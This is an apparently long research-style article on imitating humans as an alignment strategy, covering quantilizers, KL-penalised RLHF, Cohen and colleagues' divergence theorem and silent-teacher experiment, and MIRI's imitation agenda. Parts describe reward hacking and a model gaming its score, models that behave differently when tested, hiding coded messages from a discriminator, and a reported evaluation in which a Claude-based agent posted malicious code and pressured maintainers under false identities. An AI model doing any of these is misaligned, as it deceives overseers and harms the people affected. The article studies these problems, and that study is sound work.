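Researchers have applied similar ideas to language models, where a strong model's reasoning may be correct but too unlike a student model's own for the student to reproduce. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) selects solutions that are both correct and "reachable", meaning the student could plausibly have written each step itself. These two conditions correspond closely to Hugh's instructions to do the task and to look like Arthur. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), the teacher revises or repairs the student's own drafts, and a frozen model matched to the student then screens and ranks the results.

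*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) uses a discriminator to test whether reasoning passes as the work of the student's own model family. A discriminator smaller than the generator learned shortcuts and gave it no useful signal, as Christiano's condition of rough parity would suggest.

No published experiment appears to have run the full game, in which a human demonstrator, an imitator and a discriminator all keep adapting to one another. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes adversarial imitation as a contest between two components, a policy and a discriminator. None of the human studies included a discriminator that kept learning, and the machine studies had no human in Hugh's role. In several of the machine studies, the teacher itself maximized reward, so even a perfect copy would lack the protection that human judgement was supposed to provide. No one, therefore,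 appears to have tested whether a person can keep finding acceptable methods while Eva keeps finding new ways to tell them from Arthur's.

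## Limited departures from human behaviour: rating, quantilizing and penalties

A system has to depart from human behaviour to achieve more than human methods can. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano distinguished two levels at which a system could fall back on maximization. At the level of outcomes, it infers what the person wants and pursues that. At the level of actions, it maximizes a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. Other proposals limit how far the system may depart from human behaviour.

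### Choosing the action with the highest rating

Christiano's *In defense of maximization* considers an approval-directed system whose overseer occasionally reviews its actions, as in meeting halfway. The system chooses every action to maximize the approval it would get if the overseer reviewed it.

The worry is that approval is only a proxy for good consequences. The two usually agree, but they are most likely to differ at extreme ratings, and a maximizer picks the highest-rated option. Suppose a hospital's AI can generate 10,000 fundraising plans. All but one are honest, and the overseer would rate them between 1 and 9. The other contains a misleading forecast that would earn it a 10. A system that picked a plan at random would choose the misleading one once in 10,000 times, but a system that picks the top-rated plan would choose it every time. A more capable system can consider more plans,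 so it is more likely to find one like this.

Christiano gave four reasons for thinking that this was probably not a deal-breaker:

- The overseer rates actions, not consequences. A system scored on money received can look anywhere in the world for a perverse way to raise the figure. An approval-maximizer can gain only by misleading or attacking the overseer, which Christiano thought was a much easier problem to address.
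- While judging a proposal, the overseer can consult other AI systems of similar power. They can point out misunderstandings and raise the strongest objections, or two of them can argue for rival proposals while the overseer moderates.
- Before judging anything, the overseer can use slightly weaker AI systems to look for flaws in the rating process. This matters most for flaws that nobody can repair afterwards, such as a proposal that takes over the overseer's computer as soon as it appears on the screen.
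- The system's internal steps could also be approval-directed. An overseer would try not to approve of a step that searches for ways to mislead people, even if that step would raise the final rating. This has to stop at some basic routines, but they might be weaker than the overseer and so less dangerous.

When the overseer rates actions, the remaining danger is deception, which the overseer depends on AI advisers to detect. If those advisers also seek approval, they may mislead the overseer too. Setting the advisers against each other helps only if an honest objection is more convincing than a dishonest defence. Christiano thought the biggest question was whether approval-direction was a plausible way to organise a system's internal behaviour.

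How well rating works also depends on the system's ability, so Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* matched rating to weak systems and copying to very powerful ones. A weak program might write clumsy appeals to donors, but the overseer would see their flaws, and the ratings would steer it towards better ones. If it tried to copy the fundraiser instead, it might reproduce only the fundraiser's failures. A far more capable system could probably find a proposal that fools the overseer, but it could also predict what the fundraiser would write.

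A system with uneven abilities is a problem for both methods. It might be very good at winning people's trust but lack the fundraiser's judgement about local donors, so it could mislead a rater and still be a poor copy. Jones and Bergen's Turing test games suggest that this combination is realistic, since GPT-4.5 persuaded most interrogators that it was human although its conversations differed detectably from a person's.

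### Sampling from the best of what a person might do

In 2015, Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a compromise between copying and maximizing. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), it ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction. The base distribution might contain the actions open to a person, each weighted by how likely the person is to take it.

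Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives the formal definition. Let D(a) be the probability that the person takes action a, and let q be the fraction to keep. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the best ones until their total probability under D reaches q. It then chooses among them in proportion to D, so the probability that it takes action a is

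Q(a) = D(a)/q for the actions it keeps, and 0 for the rest.

An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is at most D(a)/q. If q = 1, the quantilizer copies the person. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions the person might take.

The safety bound follows directly. Let h(a) be the harm that action a does and that the score ignores, with h(a) never negative. Since Q(a) is at most D(a)/q for every action,

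E_Q[h] = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) h(a) = E_D[h]/q.

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the harm that the person would cause, and this bound holds without anyone knowing h. With q = 0.01, the factor is 100, so if the fundraiser's average letter does £2 of harm not counted in the score, the quantilizer's does at most £200. If the fundraiser would commit fraud one time in a billion, the quantilizer would do so at most one time in ten million. Over a million letters, the chance of at least one fraud rises from about 0.1 per cent to at most 10 per cent. When the score is money received, the quantilizer may well reach this limit, because the most lucrative frauds are probably in the top 1 per cent.

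A comment on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* describes sampling N actions from the base distribution and taking the best, which is easier than quantilizing and almost as good. An action can be chosen only if it is in the sample, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability, D(a). Choosing the best of 100 letters written by a simulated fundraiser therefore puts the same limit on each letter's probability as quantilizing with q = 0.01.

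Taylor also proved that if all anyone knows is that the base distribution's expected harm is at most k, no other strategy scores higher for the same guaranteed limit on expected harm. Carey explains the reasoning in the post *When to use quantilization*. Suppose a strategy takes some action r times as often as the person would. In the worst case, all of the hidden harm is in that action, so the strategy's expected harm is rk. For a maximizer that always takes an action the person would take once in a billion times, r is a billion. A developer who wants a guarantee therefore has to cap r for every action. Under a cap of 1/q, the highest-scoring strategy gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows and the rest none, which is what a quantilizer does.

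### When the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The bound assumes that every effect the score ignores is a harm. Suppose half of the fundraiser's letters are warm and half are pushy. A warm letter earns £100 of goodwill that the score ignores, while a pushy one loses £100 of goodwill but brings in more money now. These hidden effects average zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 sends only pushy letters and loses £100 of goodwill on each, although the bound would limit its average loss to twice the fundraiser's, which is zero.

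Carey worked out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about these hidden effects. Quantilizing is best if the effects can be arbitrarily bad but only moderately good. If losses have a limit and benefits do not, either pure imitation or pure optimization does better than quantilizing. If neither has a limit, only pure imitation gives any guarantee. Carey considered this last assumption the right one for a fully general, autonomous task, because an action can have complicated effects long afterwards.

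He also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward, and a reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, another learner trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers, which imitated the best-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the reinforcement learners by the true measure on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, quantilizing with q = 0.01 was substantially better at hopping but somewhat worse at pinball and at driving a car up a hill. Of the three tasks, the theory gave a guarantee only for pinball.

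According to Taylor and colleagues, the main difficulty is choosing the base distribution. A random action from the top 1 per cent should probably solve the task, but a random action from the whole distribution should still be safe. These requirements conflict when the task is hard. If a researcher has a one in a billion chance of finding a cure for a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten million chance. To find the cure reliably, q would have to be about one in a billion, and the bound would then allow up to a billion times the researcher's expected harm.

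The base distribution also has to include actions the machine can carry out. The human in Christiano's block-stacking example never stacks slowly, so a quantilizer based on that human can never do so either, however high slow stacking scores.

MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where a system makes many decisions. If a system quantilizes each email separately with q = 0.01, a fraud that takes three emails can be a million (100³) times as likely as it would be if the fundraiser wrote them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as the developer turns it, while the risk rises until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI's announcement suggests, more hopefully, that a quantilizer could avoid handing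 its work to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. But if the fundraiser would hand the campaign to such a program one time in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might do so one time in ten.

In practice, a base distribution of human behaviour will usually come from a trained imitator, and the factor of 1/q also applies to the imitator's mistakes. If the fundraiser would never forge an invoice but the imitator forges one in a million, the quantilizer may forge one in 10,000.

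### From ratings to penalties

Training language models from human feedback combines ratings with an imitator. The use of ratings comes from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method for tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate. Continuous human feedback would have required far too many hours of work, so they trained a network to predict it. *Reward engineering*, a short post on Christiano's blog, suggests the same solution.

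In some tasks, people found it easier to compare two clips than to score each one. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and 700 comparisons were enough for simulated robots to do nearly as well as they did with the true reward.

This method had few of the protections that Christiano had described for approval-direction. People judged clips of past behaviour, so the robots earned reward for visible results as well as for their actions. The raters had no AI advisers, and nothing kept the robots close to what a human would do. The main safeguard was to keep collecting comparisons during training, which stopped the robots from exploiting weaknesses in the predicted reward.

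Language model developers added an anchor. They first train a model to predict human text, which makes it an imitator, π₀. They then use reinforcement learning to find a policy π that maximizes

E_π[R(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where R(x) is the predicted rating of an output x and β sets the size of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this objective, which is

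π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy keeps the imitator's distribution but tilts it towards outputs with higher ratings. Unlike a quantilizer, it has no cut-off below which an output becomes impossible.

If ratings lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no output becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before. With β = 0.22, that factor is about 100, about the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But the limit loosens quickly when rewards add up over a long task. If the total can reach 10, the limit is about 100 to the power of 10. The limit is also relative to the imitator's probabilities, which may differ from the human's. *MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking, lists two more practical drawbacks of keeping a policy close to a safe one: the penalty is hard to tune, and the measure of distance has no connection to risk. For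 example, a harmless change of tone can increase divergence as much as a forged invoice does.

### Why a small divergence can hide a large change

Cohen and colleagues showed that a penalty of this kind can fail even when the imitator is very good, because the human and the agent can both be close to the imitator without the agent being close to the human. Suppose the fundraiser never forges an invoice and the imitator does so one time in a million. KL(human ‖ imitator), which the imitator's training minimises, is then about one millionth. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator incurs no penalty, but KL(agent ‖ human) is infinite because the agent sometimes forges an invoice and the human never does.

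Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the human and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Let K stand for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces or computes something, U for the agent's scoring function, and E for any event that has not happened before. When E occurs, then for any target score v below the best attainable, there is a policy that scores more than v and whose divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most

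K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d,

where ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far and d is a small constant. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the fundraiser behaves. Construct a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then does whatever scores highly, for example "write like the fundraiser until the first donation from Iceland, then do whatever brings in the most money".
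2. The twin's program is longer only by the number of bits in the bound, say n, so the imitator initially gives it at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the original.
3. The two have made identical predictions up to now, so no amount of past data can change that ratio.
4. When E happens, at least a 2⁻ⁿ share of the imitator's belief is therefore on twins that pursue the score. An agent that does the same diverges from the imitator by at most n bits.

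The bound does not depend on how safe the human is or how long the agent acts. More training data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complex, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this complexity grows extraordinarily slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A limit on total variation would be worse because, even if the imitation is perfect, the only actions it lets the agent take more often are those with the highest score.

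The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit, but not that training will find it. Such a policy is dangerous only if a near-maximal score requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward. No developer can build the ideal imitator, because it would require unlimited computation. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee for penalties of this kind, but does not show when a particular language model will fail.

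### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. An agent that started from Mixtral played a teacher, and Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, another model scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune because it either became negligible once the agent found a rewarding strategy or stopped the agent from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore gave the agent a strict budget of 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for the whole episode. If the imitator would do something with probability p, an agent that always does it uses ln(1/p) nats. So a budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something the imitator would do in one conversation out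 of 22,026, and 20 nats allows something it would do in one out of about 485 million.

The agents learned to send empty messages. The student often replied with an empty message too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short turns left room for more rewards. The agents used most of their allowed divergence to start this pattern in the first few turns, and continuing it took almost none. Agents with 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more turns. Agents with 10 nats stayed silent only part of the time.

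GPT-3.5-turbo then compared transcripts in pairs. The table shows how often it preferred the transcript from the first of the two.

| Pair | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator and 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Imitator and 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubted that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even one of every 22,000 real teaching conversations. If they are right, the agents diverged from human conversation by more than 10 nats while staying within 10 nats of the imitator. In longer episodes with the same total budget, the agents were silent about as often as before with 10 nats, and more often with 20. They concluded that developers should monitor total divergence instead of divergence per token.

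This is evidence for part of the argument, because the agents found a simple behaviour that the imitator had not ruled out and made it common, much as the theorem predicts. But silence is simple in its own right, whereas the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple to describe because it maximizes the score. The result was also bad but not catastrophic, and it comes from only three training runs with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little.

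### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues proposed replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

If the true description of the human is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. An agent's divergence from the human is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so keeping the agent within 10 nats of the imitator also keeps it within 10 nats of the human. The imitator gives zero probability to anything the human would never do, so no finite budget allows it. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with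 "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The proposal needs a human available to help, although requests become rarer over time. It may also rule out some of the unusual actions that would make a system superhuman, and Cohen and colleagues promise only "decently-superhuman performance". The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a group of models in place of the set of hypotheses, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out the hypothesis that matters.

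### Training for high scores in 2026

Cohen and colleagues noted that leading language models all go through reinforcement learning of this kind. Its share of total training would be a poor guide to its influence, because a small divergence can change behaviour a great deal, as in the silent teacher example.

Christiano returned to the problem of high scores at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 and warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, regard training from human feedback as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for getting a high score instead of teaching it to help people, and models are learning to game the grading.

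Christiano's example was an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code and then used false identities to pressure the software's maintainers. The agent worked against the people in its way, but the incident does not show why. Human writing contains many examples of fraud, so imitation might also have contributed.

Another of his remarks is closer to the worry in *In defense of maximization*. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him as saying that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. An overseer who sees only this behaviour cannot rely on the ratings to predict how the system will act when nobody is checking.

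In an interview that month (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano still expected better graders, along with fixes for reward hacking, to be useful for the next few generations of models. But he did not think any single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under human control.

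## Robust human imitation as an open problem in MIRI's 2016 agenda

Quantilizers and penalties usually start from a trained imitator, and in 2016 nobody knew how to train one and be confident that it would copy a person accurately on hard tasks. Taylor and colleagues listed this among the eight open problems in the MIRI agenda.

Taylor and colleagues turned to imitation because other ways of giving a system the right objective seemed so difficult. Writing a fully aligned objective by hand seemed impossibly hard to them. If a system instead learned people's goals, the learned goals might match the real ones in every case anyone had checked but differ in a case nobody had discovered. Work on another of the agenda's eight problems could partly help, by having a system stop and consult a human operator whenever its training data left the right action unclear. They then asked what would happen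 if consulting the human became the system's whole objective.

### A trusted human with time to think

"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" proposes the target "do what a trusted human would have done ...". To make this precise, it describes a system that answers a series of questions. In each round, the system receives a question x in ordinary language and returns an answer y like one a particular human would give. It can learn from a large record of questions that human has already answered, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). The open problem is to train the system with a statistical guarantee that its answers eventually become reliably good.

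The thinking time makes the target harder to observe. A hospital's files contain what its fundraiser wrote on a busy afternoon, but learning what she would have written after a week's thought requires giving her a week to think. The record therefore has to consist of considered answers, which are harder to collect.

A careless way of scoring the target could reward terrible behaviour. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that performs brain surgery on the trusted human to predict more accurately what they would have done. The human would never approve, but if the system is free to gather information and is scored only on the accuracy of its final prediction, the surgery raises its score. The question-and-answer version mostly prevents this, because the system receives only a question and an old record and can do nothing except answer. That restriction also stops it from asking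 the human when it is unsure.

### What the target can deliver

Taylor and colleagues claimed that if a system optimized this target correctly, the outcome would be no worse than if the trusted human had the AI's capabilities. They cited Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, which makes a weaker claim. His scheme can teach a machine only what the human and the machine can both do in the same way, which may be much less than either can do alone. He hoped that AI assistants could help close this gap, but the agenda's sentence omits that step.

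The wording of the target also causes a problem, because what a person would do after some thought differs from what that person would do with a machine's abilities. If a machine can test a million drug compounds overnight but exactly imitates a chemist who cannot, it will not use that ability. Developers could redefine the target as what the chemist would do with the machine's abilities, but there is no record of such a chemist to train on.

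### What a discriminator can and cannot catch

Adversarial training was one candidate method for training the imitator. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* illustrates its main strength with Sudoku. If the human always solves the puzzles and the imitator cannot, the discriminator can learn to detect the imitator's failure by looking for errors in the rows, columns and boxes, because checking a finished grid is easy. Another strength is that an imitator gets a good score if it uses an efficient procedure that copies the human well.

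The method depends on what the discriminator can judge. Taylor and colleagues noted that a discriminator that can judge grammar but not content will train the imitator to write answers that are grammatical but not necessarily correct. A more capable discriminator would fix this particular fault, so in a talk on the agenda MIRI asked whether the discriminator must be smarter than the imitator, and if so, by how much.

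Greater intelligence does not always enable a discriminator to tell an imitator from a human, because some differences are much easier to produce than to find. An imitator can copy a picture with a few changes after looking at only that picture, but checking that a picture is original may require comparing it with every picture in existence. A discriminator could therefore accept a plagiarised drawing even if the human demonstrator always draws something new. It is even harder to detect hidden messages, such as a coded message to a third party that an imitator might put in ordinary drawings of cats. If the code looks like random noise to anyone without the key, a discriminator without the key cannot detect the message, however intelligent it is.

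When a human rates a system's work, one remedy for plagiarism is to show the rater how the system produced it, including which pictures it looked at. Christiano pointed out in 2016 that this remedy is not available to a discriminator, which has to judge each output without knowing who made it. A log of a neural network's computations would reveal that a machine made the picture, even if the picture was a perfect imitation. Developers could ask both the human and the imitator for a list of sources, but an imitator that copied a picture could leave it off the list.

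### Scoring the human's answer instead

Retrodiction trains the imitator without judging its outputs. Given a question, the imitator describes a probability distribution over possible answers. The human's actual answer y is then revealed, and the imitator's score is log p_A(y), the logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer. The method is called retrodiction because the imitator must be able to show, in hindsight, that the answer had been likely.

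This largely solves the problem of hidden messages. Any probability the imitator assigns to drawings with messages in them is unavailable for the drawings the human actually makes, so its score falls even if nobody detects the message. Plagiarised pictures lower the score in the same way. But the penalty is small when the fault is rare. An imitator that would hide a message in one drawing out of a thousand loses only about 0.001 nats per drawing, so training might not correct the fault.

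The method's weakness is that the score is hard to interpret. The imitator's average loss is

E_H[−log p_A(y)] = H(p_H) + KL(p_H ‖ p_A),

where H(p_H) is the entropy of the human's answers, meaning how unpredictable they are even to a perfect imitator. Developers can measure the sum but usually don't know how it divides. Suppose an imitator cannot solve a Sudoku with 50 empty squares but can narrow each square down to three equally likely digits. Its loss is 50 × ln 3, or about 55 nats. A perfect imitator of the fundraiser could have the same loss on a short letter, simply because she might have phrased it in many ways. The figure of 55 therefore does not reveal whether the imitator is failing. A discriminator would have seen the errors in the grid.

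### Why the steps have to be reversible

Retrodiction also lacks the other strength of adversarial training. According to Arbital, a system that can imitate someone efficiently may not be able to prove efficiently that the person's answers were likely.

Suppose the fundraiser gives each major donor a 1,000-digit security code, which a program makes from 100 random digits. The program is easy to run forwards, but nobody can work out the 100 digits from the code. An imitator with the same program can make codes exactly as she does, and no adversarial test could tell them apart from hers. Each possible code has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. To be scored on that probability, the imitator would have to find the 100 digits behind the code she actually issued, which it cannot do. It can only treat the code as 1,000 random digits, with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A perfect imitator therefore scores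 no better than one that has never seen the program.

Taylor and colleagues considered variational autoencoders a particularly promising way to train imitators by retrodiction. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, had introduced the method for models with hidden variables. Such a model first generates hidden values z, for instance the plan of a letter, and then generates the output y from them. The probability of y is a sum over every z that could have produced it, usually far too many to add up. A second network, q(z|y), therefore guesses which z lies behind a given y, and training raises a lower limit on the score:

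log p(y) ≥ E_q[log p(y, z) − log q(z|y)].

The gap between the two sides is KL(q(z|y) ‖ p(z|y)), so the imitator gets full credit only if the second network can recover the hidden steps from the output, which it cannot do in the security-code example. Taylor and colleagues therefore wrote that the method can efficiently imitate people only by using "reversible" algorithms, which they called a fairly strict limitation.

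For the idea of reversibility, the agenda cited an earlier paper that Taylor co-wrote, *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013). The paper describes how to train programs to run a probabilistic model backwards one step at a time. In one example, the strength of the light and the reflectance of a surface determine how bright the surface is, and a noisy sensor records the brightness. The learned inverse infers the brightness from the reading, then infers a likely combination of light and reflectance. The paper proves that the learned inverses converge to the correct ones as training examples accumulate. Models whose steps were almost deterministic were harder to invert, because a standard sampling method could fail to produce usable examples. One remedy was to train on a looser version of the model and tighten it in stages.

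One question in the agenda is whether extra information could make an irreversible task reversible. In the security-code example, it can if the record includes the 100 random digits beside each code, because the imitator can then predict the digits first and compute the code with certainty. For ordinary work, the equivalent would be to record the fundraiser's notes and drafts as well as her letters, though people cannot write down everything they think.

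Language models trained to predict each token from the ones before it avoid this difficulty. This training is a form of retrodiction, but the model computes the probability of each visible token directly, so there are no hidden steps to recover. The difficulty returns if a model generates hidden reasoning before answering, because the probability of its answer is then a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it.

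Michael Cohen, who later worked with Hutter on the safety of imitation, was less worried about these obstacles. In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online forum post, he classed his preferred approach as retrodiction. He thought ordinary supervised learning would be enough if developers could find a practical approximation to ideal reasoning, and he took the existence of humans as evidence that they could. He admitted that this was a "non-answer" because he did not know the details.

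### Copying only the parts that matter

Any of these methods trains an imitator to copy everything about a person, including useless habits. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) looked for scores that give some features of behaviour more weight than others.

One of these ideas is to match only a few averages. If the human's answer is a number, the imitator can predict the mean and spread of the answers and draw from a bell curve with those values. Suppose the fundraiser asks half of her donors for £20 and the other half for £180. The mean is £100 and the standard deviation is £80. A bell curve with those values matches the averages, but it produces many requests that no fundraiser would make, including a negative one about one time in ten.

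A more ambitious version predicts a reward function for the human and models the human as a noisy reinforcement learner that pursues it. The system then acts by running a noisy learner with the same reward. Taylor also suggested adding proper scoring rules together. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best average score when it reports its true beliefs, and the sum of two such rules is also proper. Developers could therefore score an imitator partly on the probability it gave to the human's exact answer and partly on a few averages that matter to them.

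Taylor was unsure how safe any of this would be. The argument that a copy is safe does not apply to the extent that a system does a task differently from a human. On Arbital, Taylor hoped that a crude model of the human would not be crude in a dangerous way, and proposed looking for realistic cases in which the reward-based version misbehaves.

### Is it easier to build the engine?

Even with a good training method, imitation might be too difficult. Taylor and colleagues asked whether it could scale to imitating an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, or a topologist answering mathematical questions. They thought the imitator might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and that learning one might be significantly harder than learning to do engineering directly.

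There is a simple argument that imitating an engineer cannot be easier than producing designs as good as hers. An accurate imitator needs at least enough engineering ability to match her designs. It also has to learn which good designs she would overlook, which she would reject, and how she would describe the rest. Christiano points out that a predictor can use a planning algorithm internally, but this only makes the engineering easier, not learning how she chooses and describes designs.

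One commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* discussed this drawback in more detail, arguing that an imitator accurate enough to be safe is a much smaller target for training than a generally capable AI and needs more specific and expensive data. A capable AI can model people roughly where that is enough, but an imitator has to model quirks too, such as which images bring back which memories, because nobody knows which details of a mind it can safely leave out. The commenter therefore worried that a dangerous AI would arrive before an imitator good enough to help prevent one.

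Cohen replied that the two problems looked about equally hard, because a system that acts in the world has to model the people in it, and a system that imitates people has to model their understanding of the world. He added that the system that acts also has to spend time planning and consider what people would do in situations that never arise, whereas the imitator only has to predict them in situations they actually meet. He conceded that for chess, direct training needs far less intelligence and data than imitation. But he thought this advantage would disappear for taking over the world, because a system would have to understand how people reason strategically to defeat them.

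The concession about chess largely supports Taylor and colleagues, because designing an engine is more like playing chess than like outwitting humanity. The quality of a design depends mostly on physics and little on the designer's psychology. Commercial pressure also works against pure imitation, since a company that wants an engine has no reason to pay for an accurate copy of an engineer's oversights unless it believes the copy is safer.

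### Guarantees from asking when unsure

For the statistical guarantee, Taylor and colleagues looked to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, a framework from 2008. MIRI's account of Taylor's talk presents it as a game. An unknown true rule assigns a probability to every input, for example the probability that a person would label a picture as a cat. On each new input, the learner can either state a probability or declare the input ambiguous and see how the person labels it. It loses if a probability it states is wrong by more than a small margin ε. The learner keeps every rule that fits the data so far and states a probability only when these rules roughly agree.

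With high probability, such a learner can win while declaring only a limited number of inputs ambiguous. But known methods work only for simple sets of rules, and the true rule must be in the set from the start. Taylor considered this last condition, called realizability, unrealistic because the real world is more complicated than any hypothesis that fits inside a computer. Taylor was then working on a weaker condition, in which the system's prior Q gives every possibility at least a fixed fraction 1/k of the probability it has under the true prior P. Early results were promising in some settings, but the work was unfinished. *Embedded Agency*, which MIRI researchers published in 2019, is about the abstract theory of agents and not about training imitators.

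A general guarantee for imitators came from researchers elsewhere. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, wanted one for settings that never restart. Earlier theory had assumed that the learner could begin again after a mistake, like a driver who gets a new car after every crash. A salesperson who offends a client by email cannot restart the relationship. Their design was the basis of the pessimistic imitator that Cohen later proposed as an anchor for reinforcement learning. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible description of the human assigns to it, and asks the human with the probability left over. It works out which descriptions are plausible in three steps:

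1. It starts with a list of possible descriptions of the human, each with a prior weight.
2. Whenever the human acts, it gives more weight to the descriptions that predicted the action well.
3. It keeps each description whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that description and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developers choose.

Suppose the fundraiser writes a letter with probability 0.7 and telephones with probability 0.3. The system has kept this description of her and one other, which gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. It then writes a letter with probability 0.7, telephones with probability 0.1, and asks her with probability 0.2.

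### How much the theorem guarantees

Let w be the prior weight of the true description, θₜ the probability of asking at step t, and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true description stays on the list for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, and that

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because the sum of the cubes is finite, the probability of asking has to shrink towards zero, but the total number of questions can still grow without limit. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the sum would be finite, and the system would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and about 20,000 in its first hundred million.

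As long as the true description is on the list, the system never chooses an action by itself with more than the human's probability. When it asks the human, the human chooses as usual, which raises the overall probability of an action to at most 1 + θₜ times the human's. In the example, the fundraiser's system produces a letter with probability 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, which is 1.2 times her own rate.

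These factors multiply over time. If the system stayed this uncertain for 100 steps, a sequence of actions could become 1.2¹⁰⁰ (about 83 million) times as likely as it would be for the human. Something she would do once in a trillion times could then happen about once in 12,000. Cohen and colleagues' final theorem bounds the probability of any bad event in terms of how probable it would be if the human were acting. The bound goes to zero as that probability does, but extremely slowly.

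They tried the method on an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the choices clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million possible descriptions of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. About three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on roughly 4 per cent of those steps.

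The theorem is far weaker than this result. If all the descriptions start with equal weight, the formula's limit on the number of questions exceeds the number of steps until the system has run for about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. For a run of the length tested, the limit on bad events is informative only for events whose probability under the human has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. The proof therefore supports the design of the imitator but cannot be used to certify any real system.

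It also requires the true description of the human to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledged is infeasible in many contexts. They thought it plausible that a good approximation would be enough, but did not prove it. The developers have to set α well below w, the prior weight of the true description, without knowing w, and the paper offers no general guidance on estimating it. If α shrinks in proportion to w, the limit on the sum of the cubes grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so halving w makes the limit 16 times as large. Starting with a long period in which the human makes every decision would usually help, because it raises the weight of the true description.

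The results about events also require the environment to respond to an action in the same way whether the human or the imitator chose it. A donor who gives less after learning that a machine wrote the letter would break this condition. The theorem also differs from the agenda's problem in that its imitator needs a human who remains available, while Taylor and colleagues described a system that learns from a fixed record of answers.

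### Newer guarantees

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, also rely on an available human, whom they call a mentor. But they guarantee only that their system will avoid irreparable harm almost as well as the mentor would, not that it will resemble the mentor in everything.

Let μₜ be the probability of getting through step t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all T steps is the product of these numbers, and the system's regret is

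R = Π μₜ(mentor) − Π μₜ(system).

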